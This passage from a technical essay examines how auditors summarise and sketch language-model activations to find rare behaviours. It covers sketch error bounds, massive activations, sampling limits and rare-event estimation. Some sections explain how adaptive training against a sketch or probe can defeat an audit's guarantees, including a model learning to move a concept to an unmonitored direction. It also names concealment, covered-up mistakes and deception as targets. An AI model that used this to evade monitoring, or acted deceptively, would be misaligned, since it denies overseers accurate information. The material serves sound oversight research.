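| Exact second-moment matrix | 437,000 | 765 GB |

So the theorem is useful for about ten directions, but for 100 it requires more memory than storing the exact matrix. The theorem for leverage scores requires much more, about 36 trillion rows for k = 100 in a single layer, which is more than twice the number of tokens in Kimi K2's training set. Sharan and colleagues say their bounds are probably pessimistic, and their experiments support this.

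Even exact projection distances don't separate the rare tokens in the running example well from ordinary ones. An ordinary token has half of its energy in the tail, so its projection distance is about 0.5. A rare token has 0.1 of its energy along its special direction and about half of the remaining 0.9 in the tail, so its distance is about 0.55. A sketch with ε = 0.1 can't reliably tell these apart. If the background is even and normal, the rare token's exact distance is 6 standard deviations above the average, compared with 38 when measuring along the special direction, if it is known. Among a trillion tokens, well over a thousand ordinary ones would have a distance at least as large as the rare token's. Real tokens probably vary more than this, which would make the rare one even harder to find.

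### Less memory and a weaker promise

Sharan and colleagues also prove that any algorithm with a good pointwise guarantee needs memory at least proportional to d, even if it reads the data several times. The proof uses a known problem in which two people each hold a set of numbers from 1 to d and want to know whether the sets share a number. In the worst case, they must exchange a number of bits proportional to d.

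To turn this into a table, each person writes one row for every number in their set, with a 1 in that number's column and zeros elsewhere. One of them also adds k rows of length 1.1 in columns that neither set uses. If the sets have nothing in common, the k longer rows are the top k directions, and every other row has a projection distance of 1. If the sets share a number, its row appears twice, so its direction has a singular value of √2, about 1.41. That puts the direction among the top k and reduces the row's projection distance to 0. They could therefore solve their problem by running the scoring algorithm and passing its memory between them, which means the memory can't be much smaller than d.

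This adds little burden to an audit, because one number per coordinate takes only 1.7 MB even for the joined layers. The size of the tail and the narrow gaps matter far more.

A second algorithm avoids the lower bound by giving up the pointwise guarantee. It replaces each activation with ℓ random mixtures of its coordinates and keeps only the ℓ × ℓ second-moment matrix of the mixtures. With ℓ = 1,000, this matrix takes 4 MB, compared with 1.7 GB for a Frequent Directions sketch with 1,000 rows. The program can regenerate the random numbers from a short seed, so it doesn't need to store them.

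The guarantee limits the sum of the errors. For projection distances, the errors of all the tokens add up to at most ε times the total energy, which is the sum of the tokens' squared lengths. With a trillion tokens of squared length 1 and ε = 0.01, the total error can be 10 billion, so 10 billion tokens could have errors as large as their entire energy. Most scores will be accurate, but an auditor can't tell from this guarantee whether the scores of rare items are.

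### Experiments on ordinary datasets

Sharan and colleagues tested both algorithms on three public datasets with between 5,409 and 100,000 columns. They computed exact scores with a full SVD and labelled the highest-scoring 1–10% of rows as outliers. They then used the F1 score to measure how well the approximate scores recovered the same rows. The F1 score combines the share of flagged rows that are true outliers with the share of true outliers that are flagged.

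Sketches with ℓ about ten times k usually achieved F1 scores above 0.75, far better than the theorems would suggest. The algorithm with the pointwise guarantee was generally more accurate for the same ℓ. The lack of large gaps in the datasets' spectra did little harm to accuracy, which seemed to depend more on how much energy the top directions held. Results were best for a dataset on mutant proteins, where ten components explained 87% of the variance, and worst for the text collection RCV1, where 100 components explained 15%. By this measure, Kimi K2's activations would lie between the two if their energy falls as 1/j.

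These results are encouraging for a rough screening of activations, but they provide little evidence about very rare items. A method with an F1 score of 0.75 could miss a quarter of the outliers, and the outliers made up at least 1% of the rows. The experiments also compared approximate scores with exact ones, which doesn't show whether the highest-scoring rows were interesting.

### Massive activations and outlier coordinates

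Massive activations weaken many of these guarantees further. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines them as single values above 100 that are also at least about 1,000 times the median. In one layer of LLaMA2-7B, the four largest values were about 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, while the median was 0.2. A document of 4,096 tokens has 16.8 million values in that layer, and by a rough estimate from the published quantiles, the four largest would hold about four-fifths of the energy.

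A theorem explains why this changes the spectrum. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove that the energy of the strongest direction is at least

M + αR.

Here M is the energy of the document's first token, R is the energy of all the other tokens, and α is the share of R that lies along the first token's direction. If the first token's activation has length 100 and those of the 999 other tokens each have length 1, then M is 10,000 and R is 999. The strongest direction therefore holds at least 90.9% of the energy, even if α is 0.

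In the middle layers of Pythia 410M, the bound was nearly exact. The researchers also removed the MLP output that creates the massive values in LLaMA3 8B. The first token's activation was then at most about twice as long as the others, and the energy was no longer concentrated in one direction.

The same thing happens across a whole dataset because massive activations hardly depend on the text. Sun, Chen and colleagues found them in the same few coordinates every time. Over 100 documents, the largest value in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. The tokens with massive activations in different documents therefore all strengthen the same direction.

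As a result, any bound stated as a share of the total energy becomes looser. In Llama 3.1 8B, where one direction can hold 97% of the variance, an error of 1% of the total is as large as a third of the variance in all the other directions combined. This affects both sampling by length and the average-case guarantee above. Frequent Directions can largely avoid the problem because its bound depends only on the tail, which is the energy outside the top k directions. If the massive tokens lie along one or two directions, those directions are among the top k and don't contribute to the bound.

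Massive activations can also satisfy a theorem's assumptions without making its guarantee useful. If one direction holds 97% of the energy, the table is nearly low-rank, with a large gap after the first direction. A Frequent Directions sketch with five rows then meets Sharan and colleagues' condition for k = 1 and ε = 0.1, but the projection distance combines almost everything an auditor cares about into a single number. Sharan and colleagues use the same effect in their lower-bound proof, where adding one enormous row brings the stable rank close to 1 without making the problem easier.

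Outlier coordinates are a separate problem because their values are large on many tokens, whereas massive activations occur on very few. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 outlier coordinates in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which contained massive activations. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), outlier coordinates make the activations of unrelated tokens point in similar directions, and they grow with model size.

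These coordinates weaken even the pointwise guarantee because they add to the length of ordinary tokens' activation vectors. If they account for 90% of a vector's energy, an error of 10% of its energy is as large as all the other coordinates combined.

### Which layers and models have them

Choosing a middle layer doesn't avoid massive activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces them through several Llama and Qwen models. One or two early attention or MLP steps add the huge values to the residual stream, the middle steps leave them almost unchanged, and one or a few steps near the end cancel them. In Qwen3 8B, which has 72 of these steps, step 14 adds the values and steps 70 and 72 cancel them.

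Newer designs may reduce the problem. Gated attention multiplies parts of the attention computation by learned values between 0 and 1, which can reduce an attention head's output. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that the largest value in a version of Pythia-410M was 17,536 without gating and 378 with it. In the small models of *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), gating cut the average largest value from 74.9 to 36.2. Attention Residuals, which Kimi K3 uses, cut it from 97.9 to 38.9 in a different design. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) notes that Qwen3-Next and related production models already use gating.

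Some redesigns fail to remove massive activations. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes models with a separate, protected channel for the final answer, but training recreated the massive activations inside that channel. An auditor should therefore measure how much energy a few tokens hold in each model and layer before relying on any relative error bound.

### Centring, normalizing and whitening

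The simplest fix is to exclude the tokens with massive activations. In LLaMA2-13B, only the first token of each document has them. In Mixtral-8x7B, they also occur on punctuation and on words such as "and" and "of", so excluding the first token isn't enough. Excluding tokens also means the audit no longer covers the whole dataset, unless the auditor examines those tokens separately.

The auditor should change only the recorded table, not the running model. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set four massive values in LLaMA2-7B to zero during a run, average accuracy on several tests fell from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their usual averages made almost no difference. The exact values therefore carry little information about the text, although the model works poorly without them.

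Removing the leading direction keeps every token in the audit. Delisle and Tan let this direction bypass the dictionary when they trained crosscoders on Pythia-1.4B, so the dictionary had to reconstruct only the rest. The share of the top 50 latents that reappeared when training began from a different random start rose from 3–4% to 83–93%. Normalizing the inputs gave no comparable improvement. The bypass helped less in a vision transformer, where it barely reduced the error outside the leading direction. An auditor who removes a direction should also keep each token's score along it, in case that direction carries other information about ordinary tokens.

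Centring, which subtracts the average activation, barely reduces massive activations. If one token in a thousand has a huge value in some coordinate, the average contains a thousandth of that value, so subtracting the average removes about 0.1% of the energy. Centring works much better on an outlier coordinate that has nearly the same value on every token.

Normalizing rescales every activation to the same length, so a massive token counts no more than any other. It also helps with rare directions that occur on short activations. In the four-token table, it raises the odd token's share of the energy from 2% to 25%. Normalizing is well justified in the models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues studied, because each attention or MLP step normalizes an activation before using it, so the normalized table is closer to what the next step uses.

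Normalizing activations discards their lengths and, in tokens with massive activations, shrinks every signal other than the massive values. In LLaMA2-7B, the first token's activation is more than 100 times as long as an ordinary one, so those other signals nearly disappear. Normalizing also doesn't fix outlier coordinates, which dominate each activation both before and after rescaling.

Whitening also rescales the principal directions so that they all have equal variance. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, whitened the activations of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B before training SAEs. The accuracy of single-latent probes rose from about 76% to 81%, while the share of variance explained fell by about 5%. Some other measures improved for one type of SAE but not for another. Sarawatula and Klindt warn that whitening gives noisy directions as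 much weight as informative ones.

Whitening gives every direction the same energy, so an SVD of whitened activations has no leading directions, gaps or small tail to find. Whitening is more useful for scoring tokens. Without centring, the squared length of a whitened activation is its full leverage score multiplied by the number of tokens, so unusual tokens have long whitened activations. Under the 1/j pattern, whitening one layer of Kimi K2 magnifies the weakest direction, and any rounding errors in it, 85 times as much as the strongest. Adding a small constant to every direction's energy before rescaling limits this. The resulting measure is the ridge leverage score, which Sharan and colleagues discuss as an alternative to their own two measures.

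An auditor can make some of these choices after the first pass. The second-moment matrix and the average activation are enough to centre the data, remove directions or calculate the whitening. Normalizing activations and excluding tokens change what goes into the matrix, so the auditor must decide on them beforehand or keep several matrices. For one layer of Kimi K2, each extra matrix takes only 0.2 GB, so it is practical to keep one for ordinary tokens, one for massive tokens and one for normalized activations.

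## When the data depend on earlier audit results

Random projection, sampling and randomized SVD have guarantees that hold with high probability over the random numbers the program draws. These guarantees assume that the activations don't depend on those numbers. An auditor who acts on a result and then reuses the same random numbers can break this assumption without noticing.

### A hidden premise

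Let S stand for the random numbers and A for the activation matrix. A typical guarantee has this form:

for every table A, the chance that S gives a large error on A is at most δ.

Any S works badly for some tables, because a small sketch loses some information. A table chosen independently of S is unlikely to be one of them. If the table depends on S, the guarantee no longer applies, because earlier decisions may have led to a table for which S works badly.

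Suppose a company trains 100 versions of a model and wants the one with the least energy along some worrying direction. It measures them all with the same random projection of 1,000 totals, which has a standard error of 4.5%, and keeps the version with the lowest reading. If all the versions have the same true energy and the errors are independent, the lowest reading will be about 11% too low. Measuring that version again with the same random numbers gives the same wrong reading. One round like this does little harm, but the error can grow if the company starts each new round from the last version it kept.

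The error guarantee holds for a single audit of a finished model on a fixed dataset if the auditor draws the sketch's random numbers independently of the data. But auditors have practical reasons to reuse these numbers, because machines need the same numbers to merge their sketches, and reuse makes successive audits easier to compare. If the company then trains the model further or filters its data in response to the sketch's results, the new data are no longer independent of the random numbers. Independence also fails in live monitoring if users change their behaviour when the monitor triggers a response. An auditor who chooses each direction based on previous answers has the same problem, even if the data never change.

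Data can come to depend on earlier results without anyone intending harm. Hardt and Woodruff (2012), in *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?*, give the example of a grocery store that uses a sketch to find its best-selling items and restocks accordingly, which affects later sales. Woodruff and Zhou (2026), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, argue that many harmless-looking interactions can gradually weaken a guarantee. Their examples include recommendation systems and network monitoring but not audits of language models, where it is unclear how much ordinary feedback would weaken a guarantee.

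### What linear sketches can't do

A linear sketch, such as a random projection or CountSketch, multiplies a long vector by a matrix and keeps the much shorter result. In an audit, the long vector lists every token's score along one direction, and the sum of the squared scores is the energy along that direction.

Hardt and Woodruff prove that no linear sketch much smaller than its input can stay accurate on all adaptively chosen inputs. They prove this for the easy task of telling vectors of length at most 1 from vectors of length at least B, for some B of 2 or more. If the input has n numbers and the sketch has at most n − C log(nB) rows, where C is a constant, someone who sees only the answers can very probably find a distribution of inputs on which the sketch often fails. They need to ask a number of questions at most polynomial in B and the number of rows. The result holds even if the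 sketch has unlimited computing power.

The original theorem allows inputs of unlimited precision, whereas real activations have a fixed number of bits. *Lifting Linear Sketches* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) closes this gap by extending the result to sketches and data made of bounded integers. *A Strong Separation for Adversarially Robust ℓ₀ Estimation for Linear Sketches* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) covers sketches that count nonzero entries, which an auditor might use to count the tokens on which an SAE latent is active. It shows that about r⁸ adaptive questions are enough to defeat an integer sketch of this kind with r rows.

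### The quadratic barrier

When questions don't depend on earlier answers, the number an auditor can answer by random projection at a fixed accuracy grows exponentially with the number of totals, k. With 1,000 totals, an auditor could check all 131,000 latents of a dictionary and expect the worst error to be about 20%, provided nobody used the sketch to build the dictionary.

Adaptive questions make a sketch unreliable much sooner. Woodruff and Zhou describe a result for a standard random projection that multiplies each entry by +1 or −1. If later data can depend on earlier readings, a number of updates proportional to k is enough to push the sketch's estimate below half of the true energy, with probability at least 90%. This can happen even if data are only added.

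Adding suitable noise to the answers raises the number of safe questions to roughly k². *The Cost of Compression* (Ahmadian, Cohen and Stemmer, 2025) comes close to ruling out a design that does better. It shows that about k² questions are enough to attack any linear sketch of Euclidean length. Either a constant fraction of the answers are wrong, or the questioner obtains an input that would defeat the best estimator for those questions. The second outcome doesn't necessarily mean that the program that gave the answers makes an error.

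Cohen and Stemmer (2026), in *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier*, remove that loophole. Their theorem applies to any fixed matrix with k rows and more than 40k columns. For a target relative error of α, the number of questions needed is at most proportional to

k + α²k² log(2 + α²k).

With probability at least 90%, this produces a sequence of questions for which nearly half of the answers have errors of order α. This holds even if the answering program has access to the matrix, the questioner's full method and all earlier exchanges, and changes its rule after every question.

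The bounds in that paper give the following rough numbers for 10,000 totals and a 10% error in length, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors:

| Situation | Adaptive questions |
|---|---|
| Safe with new totals for each question | 100 |
| Safe with noise added to each answer | 10,000 |
| Safe with a newer method that also keeps track of earlier answers | 1 million |
| Enough to force errors from any linear sketch of this size | 1 million |

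The newer method's guarantee holds only if one program answers all the questions in sequence, so it is lost if several teams query separate copies of the same sketch.

The barrier still applies when the dataset is fixed and only the directions change, but the number of independent columns in the table replaces the vector's length. The joined layers of Kimi K2 have 437,000 columns, so the theorem still covers sketches of up to about 10,900 totals. For fixed data, a sketch large enough to preserve the energy in every direction at once would be safe, but for these layers it would need far more rows than the exact second-moment matrix has.

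A human auditor is unlikely to query a sketch a million times, or to find the worst possible queries by chance. An automated loop that trains a model against the sketch's readings is more worrying, because it can make thousands of queries and each training step is designed to push the reading in one direction.

### Fresh random numbers

The simplest remedy is to draw new random numbers for each audit. If the company has trained the model further, this adds no work, since the auditor has to run the new model over the data anyway.

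Making a new sketch takes more computation if the model hasn't changed and the activations are no longer stored. Hardt and Woodruff note that a new sketch of a vector can't be computed from an old sketch alone, so the auditor would have to run the model again.

The alternative is to make several independent sketches during the first run and keep each one unread until it is needed. One sketch can serve a whole round of questions, as long as the auditor chooses them all before seeing any of its answers. For the joined layers, 100 sketches of 1,000 totals take 175 GB and need about 1.3 times the compute of the forward pass. Around 440 sketches take as much storage and compute as the exact matrix. If the company filters out some documents, the auditor can rerun only those and subtract their contributions from the unread sketches.

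### Methods based on differential privacy

Researchers developed differential privacy to publish statistics about a database without revealing much about any one person in it. Here, the program adds noise to each answer so that the answers reveal little about the sketch's random numbers or the sample. The auditor can then reuse the same sketch or sample many times.

The reduction is clearest in the number of samples needed. Suppose an auditor asks Q adaptive questions about the share of documents with some property and wants each answer to be within α of the truth. Drawing fresh samples for every question requires about Q/α² documents in total, while older privacy methods require √Q/α². *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reduces this to √Q/α + 1/α², which nearly matches the known lower bound. For 10,000 questions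 and an error of one percentage point, fresh sampling requires 100 million documents, the older methods 1 million and the new method 20,000, before constants and logarithmic factors. An error of one percentage point is still far too large for studying a behaviour that occurs in one document in a million.

Privacy methods can need much more memory when items are removed from a data stream as well as added. The general framework in Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues' 2024 paper multiplies the memory by about √m for m updates. For one update per token of Kimi K2's training set, this is a factor of about 4 million.

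### Algorithms that aren't linear

The impossibility results cover linear sketches, but other streaming algorithms can do better. *Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a robust algorithm that tracks the squared length of a changing vector over long streams with deletions. The algorithm introduces new random numbers as the data arrive, and its memory grows only as a power of log n. This disproves a conjecture, held by many researchers, that any robust method for such streams needs memory proportional to n. The later paper on adaptive data analysis by Gribelyuk and colleagues reduces the memory's dependence on the relative error ε from 1/ε⁴ to 1/ε², the same as for ordinary streams. *Adversarial Robustness for Small Frequency Moments and a Weak Equivalence Theorem* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to related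 statistics, including the number of nonzero entries.

These algorithms are of limited use in an audit because each tracks a single statistic of one vector. An auditor who already knows the direction can compute the exact energy by keeping a running total of squared scores, while one who doesn't needs a summary that covers many directions.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling keeps each token with a probability that depends on how much the token adds to what the program has already seen. This method is resistant to feedback if the program draws a new random number for each token, because later data can't change an earlier decision. For uniform sampling, however, Woodruff and Zhou show that if new items can depend on which ones the program has kept, the sample can end up containing only the smallest values in the stream.

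Kenneth-Mordoch and Sapir (2025), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Online Importance Sampling*, prove that estimating a single sum of positive numbers doesn't require a larger sample when the data depend on what was sampled earlier. For preserving the energy in every direction, their bound is roughly d²/ε² tokens, compared with d/ε² when the data don't depend on the sample. For one layer of Kimi K2 and an error of 50%, that is about 200 million tokens (6 TB) instead of 29,000 (0.8 GB), before logarithmic factors. It isn't known whether the extra factor of d is necessary for methods that must decide immediately and permanently whether to keep each token.

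Merge-and-reduce avoids that factor by compressing the data in blocks, then repeatedly combining and recompressing them. *Adversarial Robustness of Streaming Algorithms through Importance Sampling* (2021) shows that existing methods of this type are robust. However, Woodruff and Zhou's bound includes a factor of log⁴ n, which is about 850,000 for Kimi K2's training set. Actual performance may be much better, but the theorem alone doesn't justify a practical sample size.

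These results cover new tokens arriving in a stream, such as live conversations. If the company retrains the model, the activations of the old tokens change too, and the auditor has to take a new sample.

### Deterministic methods

The exact second-moment matrix and Frequent Directions use no random numbers, so there is no unlucky draw to exploit through feedback. The exact matrix is a sum over the activations and is correct up to rounding for any activations. Ghashami and colleagues proved that their error bound for Frequent Directions holds with certainty for every possible table, including one designed by somebody with full knowledge of the sketch.

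In an internal audit, the people training the model may be able to see the auditor's code and random numbers. Woodruff and Zhou report that a program with little memory cannot, in general, estimate lengths with a small relative error if an adversary can see its internal state. Frequent Directions is consistent with this result because its guarantee is weaker. Its error is small compared with the tail energy, but can be as large as the entire energy of a weak direction.

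Deterministic methods also have practical drawbacks. Frequent Directions can't subtract documents that are later filtered out, because its shrinking step is irreversible. An auditor who expects filtering should keep a separate sketch for each part of the dataset, then rebuild the affected sketches and merge them all again. The exact matrix allows subtraction, but it requires a lot of computing resources for the joined layers.

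### Directions below the error term

Suppose a direction holds 1% of the energy in the joined layers, and a company trains the model until a Frequent Directions sketch with 1,000 rows shows no energy in that direction. If the error term is still 0.07% of the total, the auditor can conclude that the direction's share has fallen to at most 0.07%, a reduction by a factor of at least 14, however the company achieved it, but not that the direction is gone. If the direction had held only 0.05% to begin with, the sketch could have shown zero before and after training even if the training had no effect.

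The exact matrix has no such error term, but a rare direction can still be hard to detect against ordinary activity. In the earlier example of a trillion tokens, completely removing a behaviour that uses its direction on one token in a million would lower the reading by only about 0.14%. Further training could easily shift the ordinary activity by more than that.

Scoring every token with a known probe avoids both problems and is deterministic. But if the company trains the model to lower those scores, the model might learn to represent the same concept along a different direction. The scores would still be exact, but they would no longer measure the concept the auditor cares about.

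## Sampling, pooling and extrapolating to rare events

Reading a random 0.1% of a dataset costs about a thousandth as much as reading all of it. For Kimi K2's training set, the GPU time at Goodfire's speed would cost about $5,000 instead of $5 million. An auditor can also keep only one summary per transcript, or estimate the rate of an event that never appeared in the sample. How much information is lost through these shortcuts depends on how rare the event is and how it is spread over the data.

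### What an empty sample rules out

Suppose an auditor checks n items, drawn independently at random, and finds no example of some behaviour. If the behaviour's true rate is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np is about 3, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 3/n. If the auditor finds no examples in 3,000 transcripts, this upper limit is about one in a thousand, and lowering it to one in a million takes about 3 million transcripts.

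It can be more natural to work with the number of occurrences than with their rate. A 0.1% sample skips any given item with probability 0.999, so if something occurs 1,000 times, the sample misses every occurrence with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance of missing them all falls to 5% only at about 3,000 occurrences, regardless of the dataset's size.

Even so, a small sample can do as well as a sketch if the auditor knows which direction to check. In the earlier example of a trillion tokens, a Frequent Directions sketch with about 1,000 rows could show nothing along a direction even if up to 5 billion tokens, or 0.5%, scored strongly on it. If none of 600 random tokens scores strongly, the limit is the same, but it holds with 95% confidence instead of certainty.

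### Tokens from the same document

The 3/n rule requires independent draws, but tokens from one document share a topic and are linked by attention. A behaviour such as covering up a mistake might appear throughout one long transcript and not at all in the next thousand.

Suppose an auditor reads 1,000 transcripts of 10,000 tokens each, and no token scores above the threshold. The auditor made only 1,000 independent draws, so up to 0.3% of transcripts could still contain the behaviour. If it fills those transcripts, its rate per token is also 0.3%. Treating the 10 million tokens as independent would give an upper limit on that rate of 3 in 10 million, which is 10,000 times lower.

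Clustering also makes a miss more likely. If the 1,000 occurrences all lie in 10 documents, a 0.1% sample of documents misses all of them with probability 99%, compared with 37% if each were in a different document.

Drawing single tokens from across the dataset avoids this problem but saves little compute, because the model has to process all the text before a token to produce its activation. With documents of 4,096 tokens, a 0.1% sample of tokens still takes about three-quarters of the full computation. Whole transcripts can be related too. If one user or automated task produced thousands of them, the auditor should count users or tasks as the independent draws.

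### Averages and maxima

Pooling reduces a transcript to one number for each direction or latent. The model still processes every token, so pooling saves no compute, but it makes the records much smaller. In Goodfire's run, each compressed activation took up 11 kilobytes. At that size, one layer of Kimi K2's activations for 3 million transcripts of 10,000 tokens each would take up 330 TB, while one average activation per transcript would take up 33 GB.

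Pooling activations by mean or by maximum affects which latents stand out in a transcript. Suppose an SAE latent has an activation of 20 on 5 tokens of a 10,000-token transcript and zero on the rest. Its mean is 0.01 and its maximum is 20. Another latent with an activation of 0.1 on every token has a mean and a maximum of 0.1. The second latent's mean is ten times higher than the first's, but the first latent's maximum is 200 times higher than the second's.

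Noise also affects the mean and the maximum differently. Suppose ordinary probe scores are independent and normal, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 10,000 scores is then typically about 3.9, so five tokens that score 10 clearly stand out in the maximum. They raise the mean by only 0.005, half its standard error. A shift of 0.1 on every token raises the mean by ten standard errors but barely changes the maximum. The typical maximum also grows with length, from about 3.2 for 1,000 tokens to 4.4 for 100,000, so a fixed threshold on the maximum flags long transcripts more often.

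For a linear probe, the mean score equals the score of the mean activation, so an auditor who keeps only average activations (leaving out tokens with massive activations) can still apply new probes later. The maximum score has to be computed for each probe direction while the individual activations are available.

### Dictionaries for whole turns

SAE latents are not linear, so averaging them is less simple, but their number still makes it attractive. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of latent activations, many of which concern only syntax or particular words.

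In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) trained an SAE on the average activation of each turn, meaning one message from the user or the model. They used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and a public collection of a million chats. The SAE describes a turn of any length with about 128 active latents. Averaging keeps what is steady across the turn, such as topic or tone, and smooths out what changes from token to token.

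In one example, the model wrongly states that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95. The turn-averaged SAE has an active latent for incorrect answers to such puzzles, while the active latents of an ordinary SAE cover digits and numerical reasoning but not the error.

Der and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge lists of latent descriptions for 2,000 turns. The judge chose the list of turn-averaged latents as the more complete description of a turn 79.7% of the time, over the max-pooled latents of an ordinary SAE. This may partly reflect the labelling, since Claude had described the turn-averaged latents from whole turns and the ordinary ones from individual highlighted tokens. When the judge had to match a list of latents to the right turn out of ten, it succeeded 95.0% of the time with max-pooled latents and 73.9% with turn-averaged ones. This matching task is closer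 to an auditor's search for unusual items, because it involves picking out a turn by its distinctive details.

An auditor can't simply apply an ordinary SAE to averages, because in the same experiments its squared error was 36% of the energy on averages, compared with 16% on single tokens. The turn-averaged SAE's error was 10% on averages but 180% on single tokens, which is worse than reconstructing every activation as zero.

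*Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* uses max-pooled latents to explore whole datasets. Llama 3.3 70B processes each text, and each latent's highest activation serves as a tag for that text. In one test, the researchers planted odd combinations, such as Croatian text full of emojis, in a collection of 10,000 texts. They looked for pairs of latents that occurred together unusually often, and found relevant pairs even with 10 planted texts. Giving a language model the whole collection and asking it for interesting patterns was unreliable.

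Ten texts in 10,000 is still a rate of one in a thousand. The method also discards very rare latents before it looks for pairs, because they distort the measure of co-occurrence. This makes it unsuited to one-in-a-million behaviour. When Llama reads text from another model, its activations describe the text, so they can't be used to detect internal signs of concealment in the model that wrote it.

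### Estimating an event that never appeared

A rare failure may not occur anywhere in the dataset. Low-probability estimation is the problem of estimating how likely such a failure is on a specified distribution of inputs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) introduced the problem for language models, following earlier work on image classifiers.

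They asked how often a small transformer would choose a particular next token on inputs of random tokens, such as random Python tokens ending in a colon. They tested models with one, two and four layers on eight input distributions. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 4.3 billion random inputs, and they kept target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method was limited to about 65,500 model runs. If the model never chose the target token in that many random runs, the 3/n rule would only put the token's probability below about 1 in 22,000.

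The more accurate methods in their tests used importance sampling:

1. Find a new input distribution that makes the target output much more likely. Wu and Hilton used gradients to see which input tokens raise the target's score.
2. Draw inputs from this distribution and run the model on them.
3. Give each success a weight equal to its input's probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the new one. Failures get zero.
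4. Average these numbers over all the draws.

Suppose one input in a million produces the target, and the new distribution makes each such input 100,000 times more likely. About 100 of every 1,000 draws then produce the target. Each of these has a weight of 1/100,000, so the average over all 1,000 draws is about one in a million, which matches the true rate.

Importance sampling returns an estimate of zero if none of the sampled inputs produces the output. Wu and Hilton give the extreme case of a model that computes a cryptographic hash. It is infeasible to find an input that produces a chosen output, but the output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

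Their alternative, quadratic logit decomposition, works on activations and doesn't need a successful input. (A logit is the score a model gives to each possible next token.)

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the activation just before the model converts it into logits.
2. Whiten the activations, and find the shortest whitened vector that would make the model choose the target token.
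3. Split every activation into a part along that vector's direction and a remainder.
4. Combine each of the n parts with each of the n remainders, which gives n² synthetic activations.
5. Report the fraction of these for which the target token has the highest logit.

With 65,500 runs, this produces about 4.3 billion combinations, and sorting the parts first avoids checking every combination. But the method treats the part and the remainder as independent, while whitening ensures only that they are uncorrelated. Suppose three activations have parts −1, 0 and 1, and remainders 1, 0 and 1. The two are uncorrelated, but a part of 1 never occurs with a remainder of 0. If the target needs exactly that pair, its true rate in this data is zero, but the method's estimate is one in nine.

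Importance sampling did better than quadratic logit decomposition, but only after Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates. Their error measure was undefined for estimates of zero, so they transformed each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, which an auditor wouldn't have.

### Splitting a rare event into steps

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested the methods on the same models and range of probabilities without this adjustment. They also added a method based on multilevel splitting, which turns one very rare event into a series of fairly common ones. It starts with a population of activations drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution fitted to real ones, and scores each by how far the target's logit is above the highest other logit. A score of zero or more means that the model would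 choose the target. The program then repeats these steps:

1. It sets a threshold that a certain fraction of the population exceeds.
2. It discards the activations below the threshold and replaces them with copies of the survivors.
3. It moves the copies by small random steps that keep them plausible under the fitted distribution, and rejects any step that falls below the threshold.

When the threshold reaches zero, the program multiplies together the fractions that survived at each level. If a tenth survive at each of nine levels, the estimate is 10⁻⁹, although each step only had to estimate a probability of one in ten.

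The best method depended on how heavily underestimates were penalised. When overestimates and underestimates were penalised roughly equally, splitting did best on the one- and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition did better than splitting because it tends to overestimate. Wu and Hilton's error measure penalises underestimates more, giving a penalty of 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens.

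An auditor trying to rule out a catastrophe might reasonably prefer the method that tended to overestimate in these tests, but its estimates are not proven upper bounds. The overestimates were also largest for the rarest events, where they would cause the most false alarms.

Parulekar and Liu note that splitting can reach activations that no real text produces, and that the fitted distribution may have the wrong tails. The reference probabilities are also noisy for the rarest tokens. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives a relative standard error of 48%. The experiments cover single-token outputs from tiny models on random input, so they provide little evidence about how well any of these methods would estimate the probability of deception by a frontier model.

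Splitting also works without access to activations. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues applied it to prompts for ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026). Using 3,700 queries, they estimated that Sonnet at high reasoning effort has a 0.03% probability of producing a response of at least 20,000 tokens. A plain random sample of that size would contain about one such response.

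The prompts were strings of 40 tokens, drawn at random from a distribution that depended on a second model's token embeddings. Changing the second model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. The study covers only overlong and repetitive responses, and Eshra and colleagues say that their probabilities aren't estimates of how often such responses would occur in real use.

### Forecasts from small samples

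A developer usually wants to know whether a failure will appear among millions of real requests. Jones and colleagues forecast this from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a random answer to that query shows the failure. This probability can still be 1 in 10,000 when all the sampled answers to a query are safe. In their method, the negative logarithm of the highest elicitation probabilities shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

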